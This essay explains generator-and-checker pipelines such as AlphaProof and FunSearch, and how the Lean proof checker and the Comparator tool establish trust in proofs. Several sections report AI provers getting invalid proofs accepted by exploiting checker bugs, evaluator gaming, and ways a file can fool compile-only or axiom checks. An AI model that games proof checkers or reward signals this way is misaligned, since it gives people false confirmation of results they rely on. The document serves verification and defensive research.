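# Generator and checker pipelines in machine mathematics and program search

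## Finding an answer and checking it

A generator and checker pipeline divides problem-solving between two programs. The *proposer* produces candidate answers, such as proofs, geometric constructions or pieces of code. The *checker* tests each candidate, and only those that pass count as solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and FunSearch work this way, as do many later theorem-proving systems. The proposer usually contains a large language model, a neural network that generates text. These models often produce fluent but incorrect mathematics. In the three DeepMind systems, the checker is conventional software with no learned part.

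People who solve problems usually have some sense of whether their answer is right. A pipeline can deliver correct answers even when its proposer has no such sense, for simple arithmetic reasons.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a high-school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every divisor up to the square root (about 90) in that time, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He then started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

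Someone who divides by the primes in order reaches 83 at the twenty-third attempt. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, whether the factors came from division, the trick or a lucky guess. As the numbers grow, the difference in work between finding factors and checking them grows too. *Jevons' Number*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, recounts how the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1870s that multiplying is easy but recovering the factors is hard. According to the slides, he offered 8,616,460,799 as an example and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know its factors. They are 89,681 and 96,079, which a reader can confirm with a pencil in a few minutes.

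Pomerance writes that in factoring, one can "get by quite nicely without proving a theorem that a method works" in general, because anyone can check a claimed factor. The standard estimate of how long his family of factoring methods takes is a conjecture based on the unproved assumption that certain auxiliary numbers behave as if they were random. One of these methods had nonetheless factored a famous 129-digit number by 1994, and anyone could confirm the factors without relying on the conjecture. The methods also routinely produce useless results, which the person running them discards before trying another combination of auxiliary numbers. For 2041, one combination gives the divisor 13, while another gives only the divisor 1.

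Questions differ in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives sudoku as a case where checking is much easier, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some claims are much easier to make than to check. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. He adds that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading the code. With formal proof languages, someone has to translate the mathematics first, but a machine can then do the checking that would otherwise need an expert reader.

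Unlike a successful search, an unsuccessful one generally leaves nothing to check. A student who gave up factoring 8051 after dividing by 79 would have stopped one prime short of the answer, and nothing in their written work would show it.

### The loop

The proposer produces a candidate, and the checker tests it. The system then either keeps the candidate or discards it and generates another. Many systems also use past verdicts to guide future proposals.

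That last step can work in different ways. In FunSearch, described by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the language model stays frozen. The system discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or return invalid output. It stores the rest with their scores and builds each new prompt from two stored programs, favouring high scorers. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples. AlphaProof, described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, keeps training its neural network on the proofs and disproofs that pass the checker, and filters out the failed attempts.

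Even a poor proposer can succeed with enough attempts, because only one candidate has to be right. Suppose that each candidate is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000 and *n* is a million, that chance exceeds 99.99%. A worse proposer needs more attempts, and so more computation, but the answers that pass are still right if the checker never passes a wrong candidate.

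The checker's reliability matters more as the proposer gets worse. Suppose a fraction *p* of the candidates are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *p* is one in 100,000 and *f* is one in a thousand, only about 1% of the accepted candidates are right. A loop of this kind therefore needs a checker with *soundness*, meaning that it accepts only what its logic or specification allows. A nearly sound checker is a poor substitute when the proposer makes a million guesses.

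The calculation also assumes that *p* is above zero and that the attempts are independent, but both assumptions can fail. A model with a fixed misconception about a problem will repeat it, and a million attempts based on the same wrong idea are no more useful than one. The system then solves fewer problems, but the solutions it accepts are still correct.

### Lean for a newcomer

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. According to the *Introduction* to the Lean Language Reference, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013; the current major version, Lean 4, dates from 2023. Lean's users maintain a shared library called Mathlib, which has passed 200,000 theorems, according to *Lean*, a talk by de Moura (2026) on the state of the project.

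Work in Lean begins with a *statement*, an exact claim in the formal language. Take the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. In Lean it reads `∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, where `∀` means "for all", `Prop` is the type of propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Hubert and colleagues use this claim to show the two styles in which a person or a program can prove something in Lean. The first style writes the proof out as an object:

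```
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one of P (here `hp`) and one of Q (`hq`). The line above is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order, which gives a proof of "Q and P". The function is therefore a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The complete formal object is called the *proof term*.

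The second style uses *tactics*, commands that transform the current goals until none remain:

```
intro P Q h
simp [h]
```

The first command introduces P, Q and a hypothesis `h` that P and Q both hold, leaving the goal `Q ∧ P`. The second command closes this goal by calling Lean's simplifier with `h`. While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, which need not look like the one-line function.

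Either way the proof term goes to the *kernel*, a small program that checks it against the rules of the logic. The check does not depend on which tactics built the term, or whether any did. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, notes that a tactic may therefore be arbitrarily complicated without adding to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a user to trust the result. Lean is useful to pipeline builders because a language model that writes tactics is just more untrusted code.

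De Moura's talk contains an even smaller example, in which a number *n* is odd if there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. Proving that 3 is odd requires a value for *k*. Lean accepts 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. It rejects 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, which lets a mathematician outline a proof and fill the gaps later. The kernel accepts the result because `sorry` brings in an axiom, `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter says that finished proofs should not use this axiom. Lean prints a warning when a proof contains `sorry`, and a command lists the axioms behind any theorem. A program that searches for proofs would find `sorry` very quickly because it closes every goal, so the pipeline has to reject it. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that leaves the placeholder in the proof term.

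The kernel also checks a proof only against the statement as written. The *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A formal statement's *faithfulness* is whether it captures the intended meaning of the original question, and no kernel checks this.

### From small kernels to AlphaProof

The separation between finding a proof and checking it is much older than language models. In 1967 Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing whole mathematical theories so that a program could check them. Robin Milner and collaborators built LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) in the early 1970s. LCF made "theorem" a protected kind of data that only the rules of inference could create, which left users free to write proof-finding code as elaborate as they liked. The HOL family of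 provers, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) all kept a small trusted core. The *Core language* chapter of the Rocq manual describes the same arrangement as Lean's, in which tactics build a term and a kernel verifies it. For most of this history, people proposed the proofs, with some help from search procedures.

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used a language model to propose proof steps. Their system, GPT-f, was the first well-known prover of this kind. It worked in Metamath, a formal system simple enough that a verifier can be written in several hundred lines of code. For each open goal, the model proposed 32 steps, and a verifier applied the valid ones, which created new goals. The search then moved to the open goal the model had reached with the highest overall probability. GPT-f proved 56.22% of a held-out set of theorems,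 against 21.16% for the previous best system. Some of its short proofs were added to the main Metamath library, which the two researchers believed was a first for deep learning.

FunSearch followed in 2023 and searched for programs instead of proofs. AlphaGeometry appeared in *Nature* in 2024. In July of that year, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together reached the silver-medal range at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Others have since taken up the approach. De Moura lists Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover among the systems that solved Olympiad problems with formal proofs, all of which used Lean.

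These systems use different kinds of checker. AlphaProof uses a *proof kernel*, which accepts or rejects a complete formal proof. AlphaGeometry uses a *deduction engine*. Its proposer suggests an addition to the diagram, such as an extra point, and the engine applies fixed rules to derive what follows, so it does much of the proving as well as the checking. FunSearch uses an *evaluator*, which runs a proposed program and returns a score. In one of its problems, the goal is to find the largest possible set of vectors in which no three sum to zero, and the evaluator returns the size of the set if it is valid and nothing if it is not. A score can guide the search toward better programs, which a yes or no alone cannot do. Scoring also makes *evaluator gaming* possible, where a program earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring code.

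### What a solver might know about itself

None of these checkers takes the proposer's confidence as an input. Such systems may still need some self-knowledge, because that term covers several different things that a solver might know.

A solver might be able to tell whether its own answer is right, but it doesn't need that ability when factoring 8051, because multiplying the proposed factors checks the answer. A student with no feeling for numbers can check that 83 × 97 = 8051 as well as a professor can.

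Predicting success is a separate ability, in which the solver estimates whether it can solve a given problem and how much effort that would take. Pomerance's trouble in the contest was of this sort. He judged correctly that he could finish the division in five minutes, but he spent the time badly, and a perfect checker would not have helped because he had no answer to check. Provers have rough counterparts of this ability. GPT-f orders its search by its own probabilities. AlphaProof's network produces a *value estimate* of how many steps remain from a given proof state, and the search uses it to choose where to look next. A bad estimate wastes some or all of the computation, but it cannot get a false proof past the kernel.

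Last, a solver might know what sort of system it is, including how its makers trained it, what its limits are, and whether it is running in a test or in real use. AlphaProof's network receives the text of a Lean proof state and returns tactics and a value estimate. I see no place in that exchange where such knowledge could enter, and its absence doesn't seem to hurt the proof search.

Which of these three abilities a generator and checker pipeline does without may depend on the step: translating the question, choosing what to attempt, steering the search, accepting a candidate or deciding to stop. The case for doing without self-knowledge is strongest when a proof kernel accepts the candidate, but it is only as strong as the trusted base on which the kernel's acceptance depends.

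## How Lean accepts a proof, and what must be trusted

Lean takes a file through several steps before the kernel accepts or rejects a proof, and a bad proof can get past some of them. The theorem from the previous section, that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", is a simple example. A file introduces it with the command `theorem` and a name, here `swap`, so that other files can refer to it.

### From text to accepted theorem

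Lean first *elaborates* the text. It works out which definition each symbol refers to, fills in details that the author left implicit, and runs the tactics. This produces two formal objects, the statement and the proof term. A misspelt name, a failing tactic or an open goal causes an error at this stage, so elaboration catches most honest mistakes.

Checking that a file compiles offers little protection against a dishonest author, because a file can change how Lean elaborates it. Users can add notation, tactics and commands, which run as ordinary programs while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use this to write formulas in something close to their usual notation. But a file can also redefine the `theorem` command, suppress an error message, or add a theorem to Lean's store of accepted results without sending the proof to the kernel. If such a file compiles without errors, that result depends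 partly on code that the proof's author wrote.

A "no errors" message can also mislead in more ordinary cases. Since `sorry` causes only a warning, a script that checks only for errors counts an unfinished proof as finished. If the `sorry` is in a lemma in another file, the theorem that uses the lemma compiles without a warning.

After elaboration, the statement and the proof term go to the kernel, which works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. It looks up any lemmas in the *environment*, the record of everything Lean has accepted so far. If a bug in the simplifier had produced a nonsensical term for `swap`, the kernel would have rejected it. When the kernel accepts a proof, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in the usual editor. According to the Lean Language Reference, these marks are enough for everyday work if the reader trusts whoever wrote the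 imported files.

That trust matters because the kernel checks a proof relative to the environment. An *axiom* is a claim that enters the environment without proof, and anyone can declare one. If an imported file declares an axiom that 0 = 1, every statement becomes provable, and the kernel will accept the proofs.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, either directly or through its lemmas. For the version of `swap` written as a one-line function, the list is empty. Proofs in ordinary mathematics often use some of Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, the type formed by treating them as the same. Any other axiom on the list, such as `sorryAx`, needs an explanation.

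Some proofs need long computations. Lean can run these as compiled machine code instead of in the kernel, which is much faster, and record the answer as an axiom. Anyone who accepts such a proof trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, along with any fast substitute code that the libraries attach to their definitions.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows the blue check marks beside a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The company's researchers found the underlying flaw while using the language model GPT-5.6 to review code. A low-level string function returned one result under its logical definition and a different result as compiled code, and the researchers derived a contradiction from the mismatch. The kernel was not at fault, since it had taken the compiled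 result as an axiom, which `#print axioms` listed next to the three standard ones. Lean's maintainers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and closed the issue five days later.

Lean generated the extra axiom's name for that one computation. Before version 4.29, a single axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler` covered all such computations. A pipeline that searches for a few forbidden names could therefore miss the new ones. It is safer to reject any proof that uses an axiom other than the three standard ones.

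### What an axiom check removed

Researchers who test automated provers commonly count a problem as solved if the proof compiles and Lean reports no `sorry`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared this test with an axiom check. The paper mainly studies a search method in which a language model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, rates them, and writes complete Lean proofs based on them. The ratings and the share of proofs that compile steer the search. Vamshi and Yang compared this method with plain repeated sampling, using three specialised provers on two sets of competition problems and two sets of physics problems. They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled under either method and compiled it again.

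No accepted proof from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B depended on `sorryAx`. The invalid proofs all came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition.

| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench | Attempts per problem | "Solved" before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
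| Repeated sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the solved problems in each row, enough to reverse a comparison. With search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's prover seemed to beat Goedel's 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed 25 to 36. Raising the number of samples from 32 to 128 seemed to let DeepSeek's prover solve five more problems, but the real gain was one.

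The invalid proofs exploited a bug that, under certain conditions, let one of Lean's search tactics leave part of a proof missing without triggering the `sorry` warning. DeepSeek's researchers had already described the pattern in Lean 4.9, and Vamshi and Yang found that it still worked in Lean 4.15. Lean still recorded the dependence on `sorryAx`, so only its messages were wrong.

Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for the invalid proofs, and their figures support that caution. At 128 attempts, the invalid share was 43% with search and 44% without it. They ran PutnamBench only once per setting, so small differences mean little. Their audit looked only for `sorryAx`, so it would have missed a proof that relied on faulty compiled code, like the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. The search used the unaudited verdict as a reward, so each invalid proof that compiled drew further attempts towards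 the plan that had produced it.

### Comparator

One weakness of `#print axioms` is that it runs in the same Lean process that has just executed the author's code. Rute (2025) also pointed out on the Lean users' chat forum that the command is user-interface code that may have bugs. He proposed a separate checker that would collect the axioms itself and compare each proof with a reference statement. An existing tool, lean4checker, is a partial solution. It reads the compiled files that Lean leaves on disk and rechecks every declaration with the kernel, which exposes theorems that some program added unchecked. But it assumes that those files have a valid format, and a determined attacker could forge them.

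Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. They treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the model intends. A system that tries enough candidates against a flawed check may find the flaw, even if nothing in the system represents it as a flaw.

To check proofs that may be malicious, the developers recommend Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. The organisers of the AIMO competitions, a series of mathematics contests for AI systems, gave feedback on its design. *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, describes the procedure. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge* file containing the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a *solution* file, which repeats the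 statement and includes the proof. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms.

Comparator compiles both files in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that lets a program read the disk but write to almost nothing except the project's build folder. Another program, also in a sandbox, exports the results as plain data, and no code from the solution runs after that. Comparator then checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they use. Without the check on definitions, a solution could redefine "prime" and prove a theorem that reads like the original but means something else. Next, Comparator checks that the solution uses only axioms on the permitted list. Finally, it runs the exported solution through the kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language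 Rust.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox isolates the solution's code and the user has never compiled the solution outside it, since that code could have altered the challenge file. The kernel must also be correct or, with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels must be. The statement in the challenge file must accurately express the original question.

Comparator is also not enough on its own when a task asks for an answer as well as a proof. A challenge might leave a blank for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solution could fill the blank with the hypothesis itself, and the trivial proof would pass every formal check. Reservoir therefore calls for a further verifier, possibly a person, whenever a challenge contains such a blank.

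### When the kernel is wrong

The usual sign of a faulty kernel is that it accepts a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. Anyone who can prove `False` can use that proof to prove any other statement.

Carneiro (2025) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. He had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if a standard set theory with some extra axioms is consistent. Lean 4 extended the kernel, mainly for speed. It added arithmetic on very large numbers, *projections*, which extract one component from a structure, and *nested inductive types*, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

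Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and testers using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and that another could turn up tomorrow.

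In the summer of 2026, Lean received a run of fault reports, most of them from people working with AI models. The least worrying faults require the attacker's code to run in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on 22 July fixed it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which covers that release, code running in the kernel's process already has more direct ways to cheat, and the fault does not affect Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists four more soundness bugs, two of which put Comparator's users at risk.

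One of the two bugs that do affect Comparator allowed an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it in nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

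De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the proof depended on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check certain arguments in nested inductive types. Nanoda did check them, but the old copy of nanoda mishandled projections, and the proof used an expression that triggered both bugs. The nanoda bug was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the faulty declaration, so the proof used a program to send it straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the fault as an implementation error that does not affect Lean's underlying theory.

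In March 2026 de Moura argued that independent kernels catch each other's errors, and slides that Lean's developers presented in June also argued that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs neither would catch alone. In the postmortem de Moura maintains that checking with an independent kernel still works, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that an author can deliberately build a single proof that exploits unrelated bugs in both checkers, and anyone who relies on a second kernel has to keep both kernels current.

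A bug from August is more troublesome for the argument, because nanoda shared it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a test that the kernel uses to decide whether an expression is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and a crafted input could exploit this to prove `False`. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. Comparator supports only the official kernel and nanoda, so a user who followed the full recommended procedure would presumably have accepted it too.

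Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found this bug using the company's internal models, and he reported two others that the same release fixed. One concerned the kernel's record of which expressions it had already found equal. The kernel chained these results together, so the result of a check could depend on earlier checks. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda caught both. In the other, a counter that tracks the use of an object in memory could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, corrupt the object and lead to a proof of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input. This is reassuring for mathematicians who check only their own work, but less so for a pipeline in which a language model proposes the proofs.

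| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check in nested inductive types (the Collatz case) | Current version rejects the proof; a week-old copy accepted it through a separate bug | Shared the fault |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejects the exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong answer about whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the bogus proof | Developers believe it unaffected |
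| Memory corruption from a counter that overflows | Unaffected | Not reported, but it runs on Lean's own runtime |

None of these four faults is known to have made the official kernel, an up-to-date nanoda and lean4lean all accept an invalid proof. But Comparator does not run lean4lean, so a user has to run it separately.

Errors can also come from libraries that the kernel uses. Lean's official Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. That version had bugs that could in rare cases make Lean's results wrong. Lean now requires a newer version. It also limits the size of the numbers that the kernel will compute, and it checks some of the rules that the kernel generates.

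### More kernels, proved kernels or smaller ones

De Moura's remedy is to have more kernels. The Lean developers host an online "arena" where anyone can submit one, and after the Collatz episode the Lean FRO promised to invest in more independent checkers. In the previous section's example, only about 1% of the candidates that a nearly sound checker accepted were correct. Requiring candidates to also pass a second checker with the same error rate and independent errors would raise that share to about 91%.

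The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the kernels' errors are independent. Two people who implement the same rules may well overlook the same case, as the bug shared with nanoda suggests. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. A search that keeps any proof both kernels accept also selects for cases where their errors overlap. Extra kernels still help because each one leaves fewer such cases for the search to find.

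Another remedy is to prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean in Lean so that he could write the program and the proofs about it in the same language. It can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. He has written down rules for Lean's type theory and proved that parts of the checker follow them. The work exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers have fixed. But the rules for inductive types are not yet complete, and Carneiro calls this the largest remaining theoretical task. The Collatz bug lay in that area, so the proofs he had finished could not have revealed it.

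Checking a proof about a Lean kernel with a Lean kernel is also somewhat circular. Carneiro grants that there are reasons to use a different language for a truly independent verifier. Candle, a version of the HOL Light prover, avoids part of the difficulty by using a simpler logic. Its creators, including Kumar, proved it correct down to the machine code. Candle does not check Lean proofs, though, so builders of AI provers who moved to it would have to translate Mathlib or do without it.

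Paulson asks why Lean's kernel contains so much. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines in one file, and ordinary code outside the kernel builds inductive types and recursive functions from a few simple rules. A mistake in that code makes a construction fail, but it cannot create a false theorem. The 2026 record gives some support to the case for a smaller kernel. Carneiro named large-number arithmetic, projections and nested inductive types as features that Lean 4 added to its kernel, and each was involved in the faults above.

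The drawback of a small kernel is that it has to justify long calculations step by step. Lean's kernel evaluates recursive functions directly, which keeps proof terms short. Paulson connects large kernels with the practice of keeping proof terms as objects, which HOL systems do not normally do. But De Moura's remedy depends on that practice, because a second kernel needs a stored proof to check. Proofs in a system that fully adopted Paulson's design would therefore be harder to check independently.

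Some work on Lean combines the two ideas. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO is developing lean-inductive-models, which translates inductive types into simpler forms that a checker can examine separately. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. This looks to me like the most promising direction because it keeps Lean's libraries and stored proofs while reducing how much a user must trust. For now, the best way to check proofs from an untrusted model is probably to run Comparator with current versions of both kernels, and to run lean4lean separately.

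### A bet on human scrutiny

A false proof that passes every kernel might still fail to convince people. Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on this. One of them expects someone to publish, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, either because Lean has a bug or because the statement is subtly wrong. He wins only if at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof and the flaw goes unnoticed for at least 48 hours.

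His case rests on how AI companies train their models. Lean checks proofs automatically, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, and models trained that way often learn to cheat. He concedes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof could find the trick, but he expects later tricks to be subtler. His opponent, who writes Lean tools professionally, also expects more kernel bugs but thinks exploits are brittle. For example, if someone writes the faulty Collatz declaration as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts can safely examine an exported proof in many such ways, and an exploit has to survive all of them.

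The outcome of the bet could depend on the size of the proof. Experts can easily search a short file for suspicious code, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits. Nobody will read all of that, so the experts would rely on automated probes, and they would first need some reason to suspect the proof.

The bet also assumes that the result is important enough for experts to examine. During training, a prover may submit millions of proofs that nobody reads. If one exploits a kernel bug, it counts as a success, and training will favour more proofs like it.

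## AlphaProof: tactic search trained on Lean's verdicts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned most of what it can do from proofs that Lean had accepted. It proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Newer provers have overtaken it, but Google DeepMind described it in enough detail to follow the proposer step by step. Its neural network improves through *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

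### A game for one player

Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a game. The position is Lean's *tactic state*, a text display of the current hypotheses and goals that human users also see. A move is a single tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or produces a new state. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1. The *return* from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a state four tactics from the end has a return of −4. Some tactics split a goal into several that must all be proved, as when "P and Q" becomes two separate goals, P and Q. The return then counts only the longest branch. If one tactic splits a goal into two branches that need 3 and 5 more tactics, the return is −1 − 5 = −6, whereas adding up every tactic would give −9.

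The rule affects which splits the system learns to favour. Splits into branches of 3 and 5, 4 and 4, or 1 and 7 tactics all take nine tactics in total, counting the split itself, so a sum would score them equally. Under the longest-branch rule they score −6, −5 and −8. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages the system to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty. The rule also doesn't penalise a few wasted steps in the shorter branch.

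The penalty does not depend on a tactic's length. One problem from the 2020 IMO asks for a proof that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) · *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is less than 1 for numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1. AlphaProof proved it with two tactics. The first uses the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to bound the product of powers by *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second calls `nlinarith`, which tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known facts, with a list of hints that includes the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *d*. The return for the whole proof is −2, although the second tactic does a good deal of algebra.

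AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement. A special tactic replaces the goal with its negation, and the same search continues from there. The tactic relies on a private axiom by which any claim follows from its own negation. This axiom is inconsistent, because the negation of `False` is true and so `False` would follow. Another private axiom temporarily closes the neighbouring goals while the search works on one of them. Neither axiom can support an accepted result, because a final check runs the complete statement and proof through ordinary Lean and allows only the three standard axioms.

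### The network and the search

The *proof network* has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. One part encodes the tactic state, a second uses the encoding to generate six candidate tactics, and a third uses it to produce the value estimate, a prediction of the return from that state.

The search builds a tree with the original statement at the root. In each round, called a *simulation*, it follows a path down to a state that it has not yet expanded and obtains six tactics for it. It runs them in Lean, discards the ones that fail, and merges any that lead to the same state. Then it passes the network's value estimate back up the path. On the way down, the search chooses at each state the tactic with the highest score on this formula:

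*Q* + *c* · *π*^(1/*τ*) · √*N* / (*n* + 1)

*Q* is high when the remaining proof looks short. It equals 0.99 raised to the power *T* − 1, where *T* is the estimated number of tactics left, so an estimate of 6 gives 0.95 and an estimate of 50 gives 0.61. The second term favours tactics the search has rarely tried. *N* is the number of visits to all the tactics at this state, *n* is the number to this one, and *π* is the probability that the network gave it. The factor *c* starts near 0.001 and grows with the number of visits, so the search follows the value estimates closely at first and spreads out later.

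The temperature *τ* is 200 in Hubert and colleagues' published settings, which almost erases the differences between the network's probabilities. If the network assigns one tactic 500 times the probability of another, the second term is only about 3% larger for it. The probabilities therefore mainly determine which tactics enter the tree, and after that the value estimates mostly guide the search. States that the search keeps revisiting also get more suggested tactics, but a second batch of six comes only after about 2,150 visits.

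Hubert and colleagues use an *AND-OR tree* to handle splits. An ordinary state is an OR node because one successful tactic is enough, and a split creates an AND node because every resulting goal needs a proof. At an AND node, the formula uses 1 − *Q* instead of *Q*, so the search favours the unproved goal that looks hardest, which would be the branch of 5 in the example with branches of 3 and 5 tactics. This is sensible because proving the easy goal is wasted effort if the hard one turns out to be impossible. A strong exploration term ensures that the search still visits the other goals.

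AlphaProof takes much of this design from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero had to commit to a move before its opponent replied, but AlphaProof's environment can restore any earlier proof state. AlphaProof therefore keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can drop one line of argument and return to another at any time.

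The network influences only which tactics the search tries, which of them it follows up and which open goal comes next. It cannot declare a goal proved. That happens only when a tactic closes the goal in Lean, and the final check receives only the proof, not the network's value estimates.

### Training on proofs and disproofs

The network first learned to predict the next *token*, or word fragment, in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from this collection so that it could not contain proofs of the test problems. The network then trained on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from the human-written proofs in Mathlib, from which it learned Lean's syntax and began to estimate how many steps a proof still needs. This stage took only about 10 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a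 day.

The main reinforcement learning stage needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. Many of the translations are inaccurate, but even an inaccurate translation is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

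A program called the matchmaker assigns these statements to AlphaProof, half the time to prove and half the time to disprove. It prioritises statements that AlphaProof has not tried or solves only on some attempts. It rarely assigns a statement that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row, and never reassigns one that AlphaProof has disproved.

When an attempt succeeds, the network trains on the states and tactics in the proof, learning to suggest those tactics and to predict the returns the proof achieved. These examples make up 90% of the training data, and the rest comes from Mathlib. Failed attempts contribute nothing, so the value estimate is trained only on provable goals. It is therefore closer to a prediction of proof length, assuming a proof exists, than to a probability that one exists.

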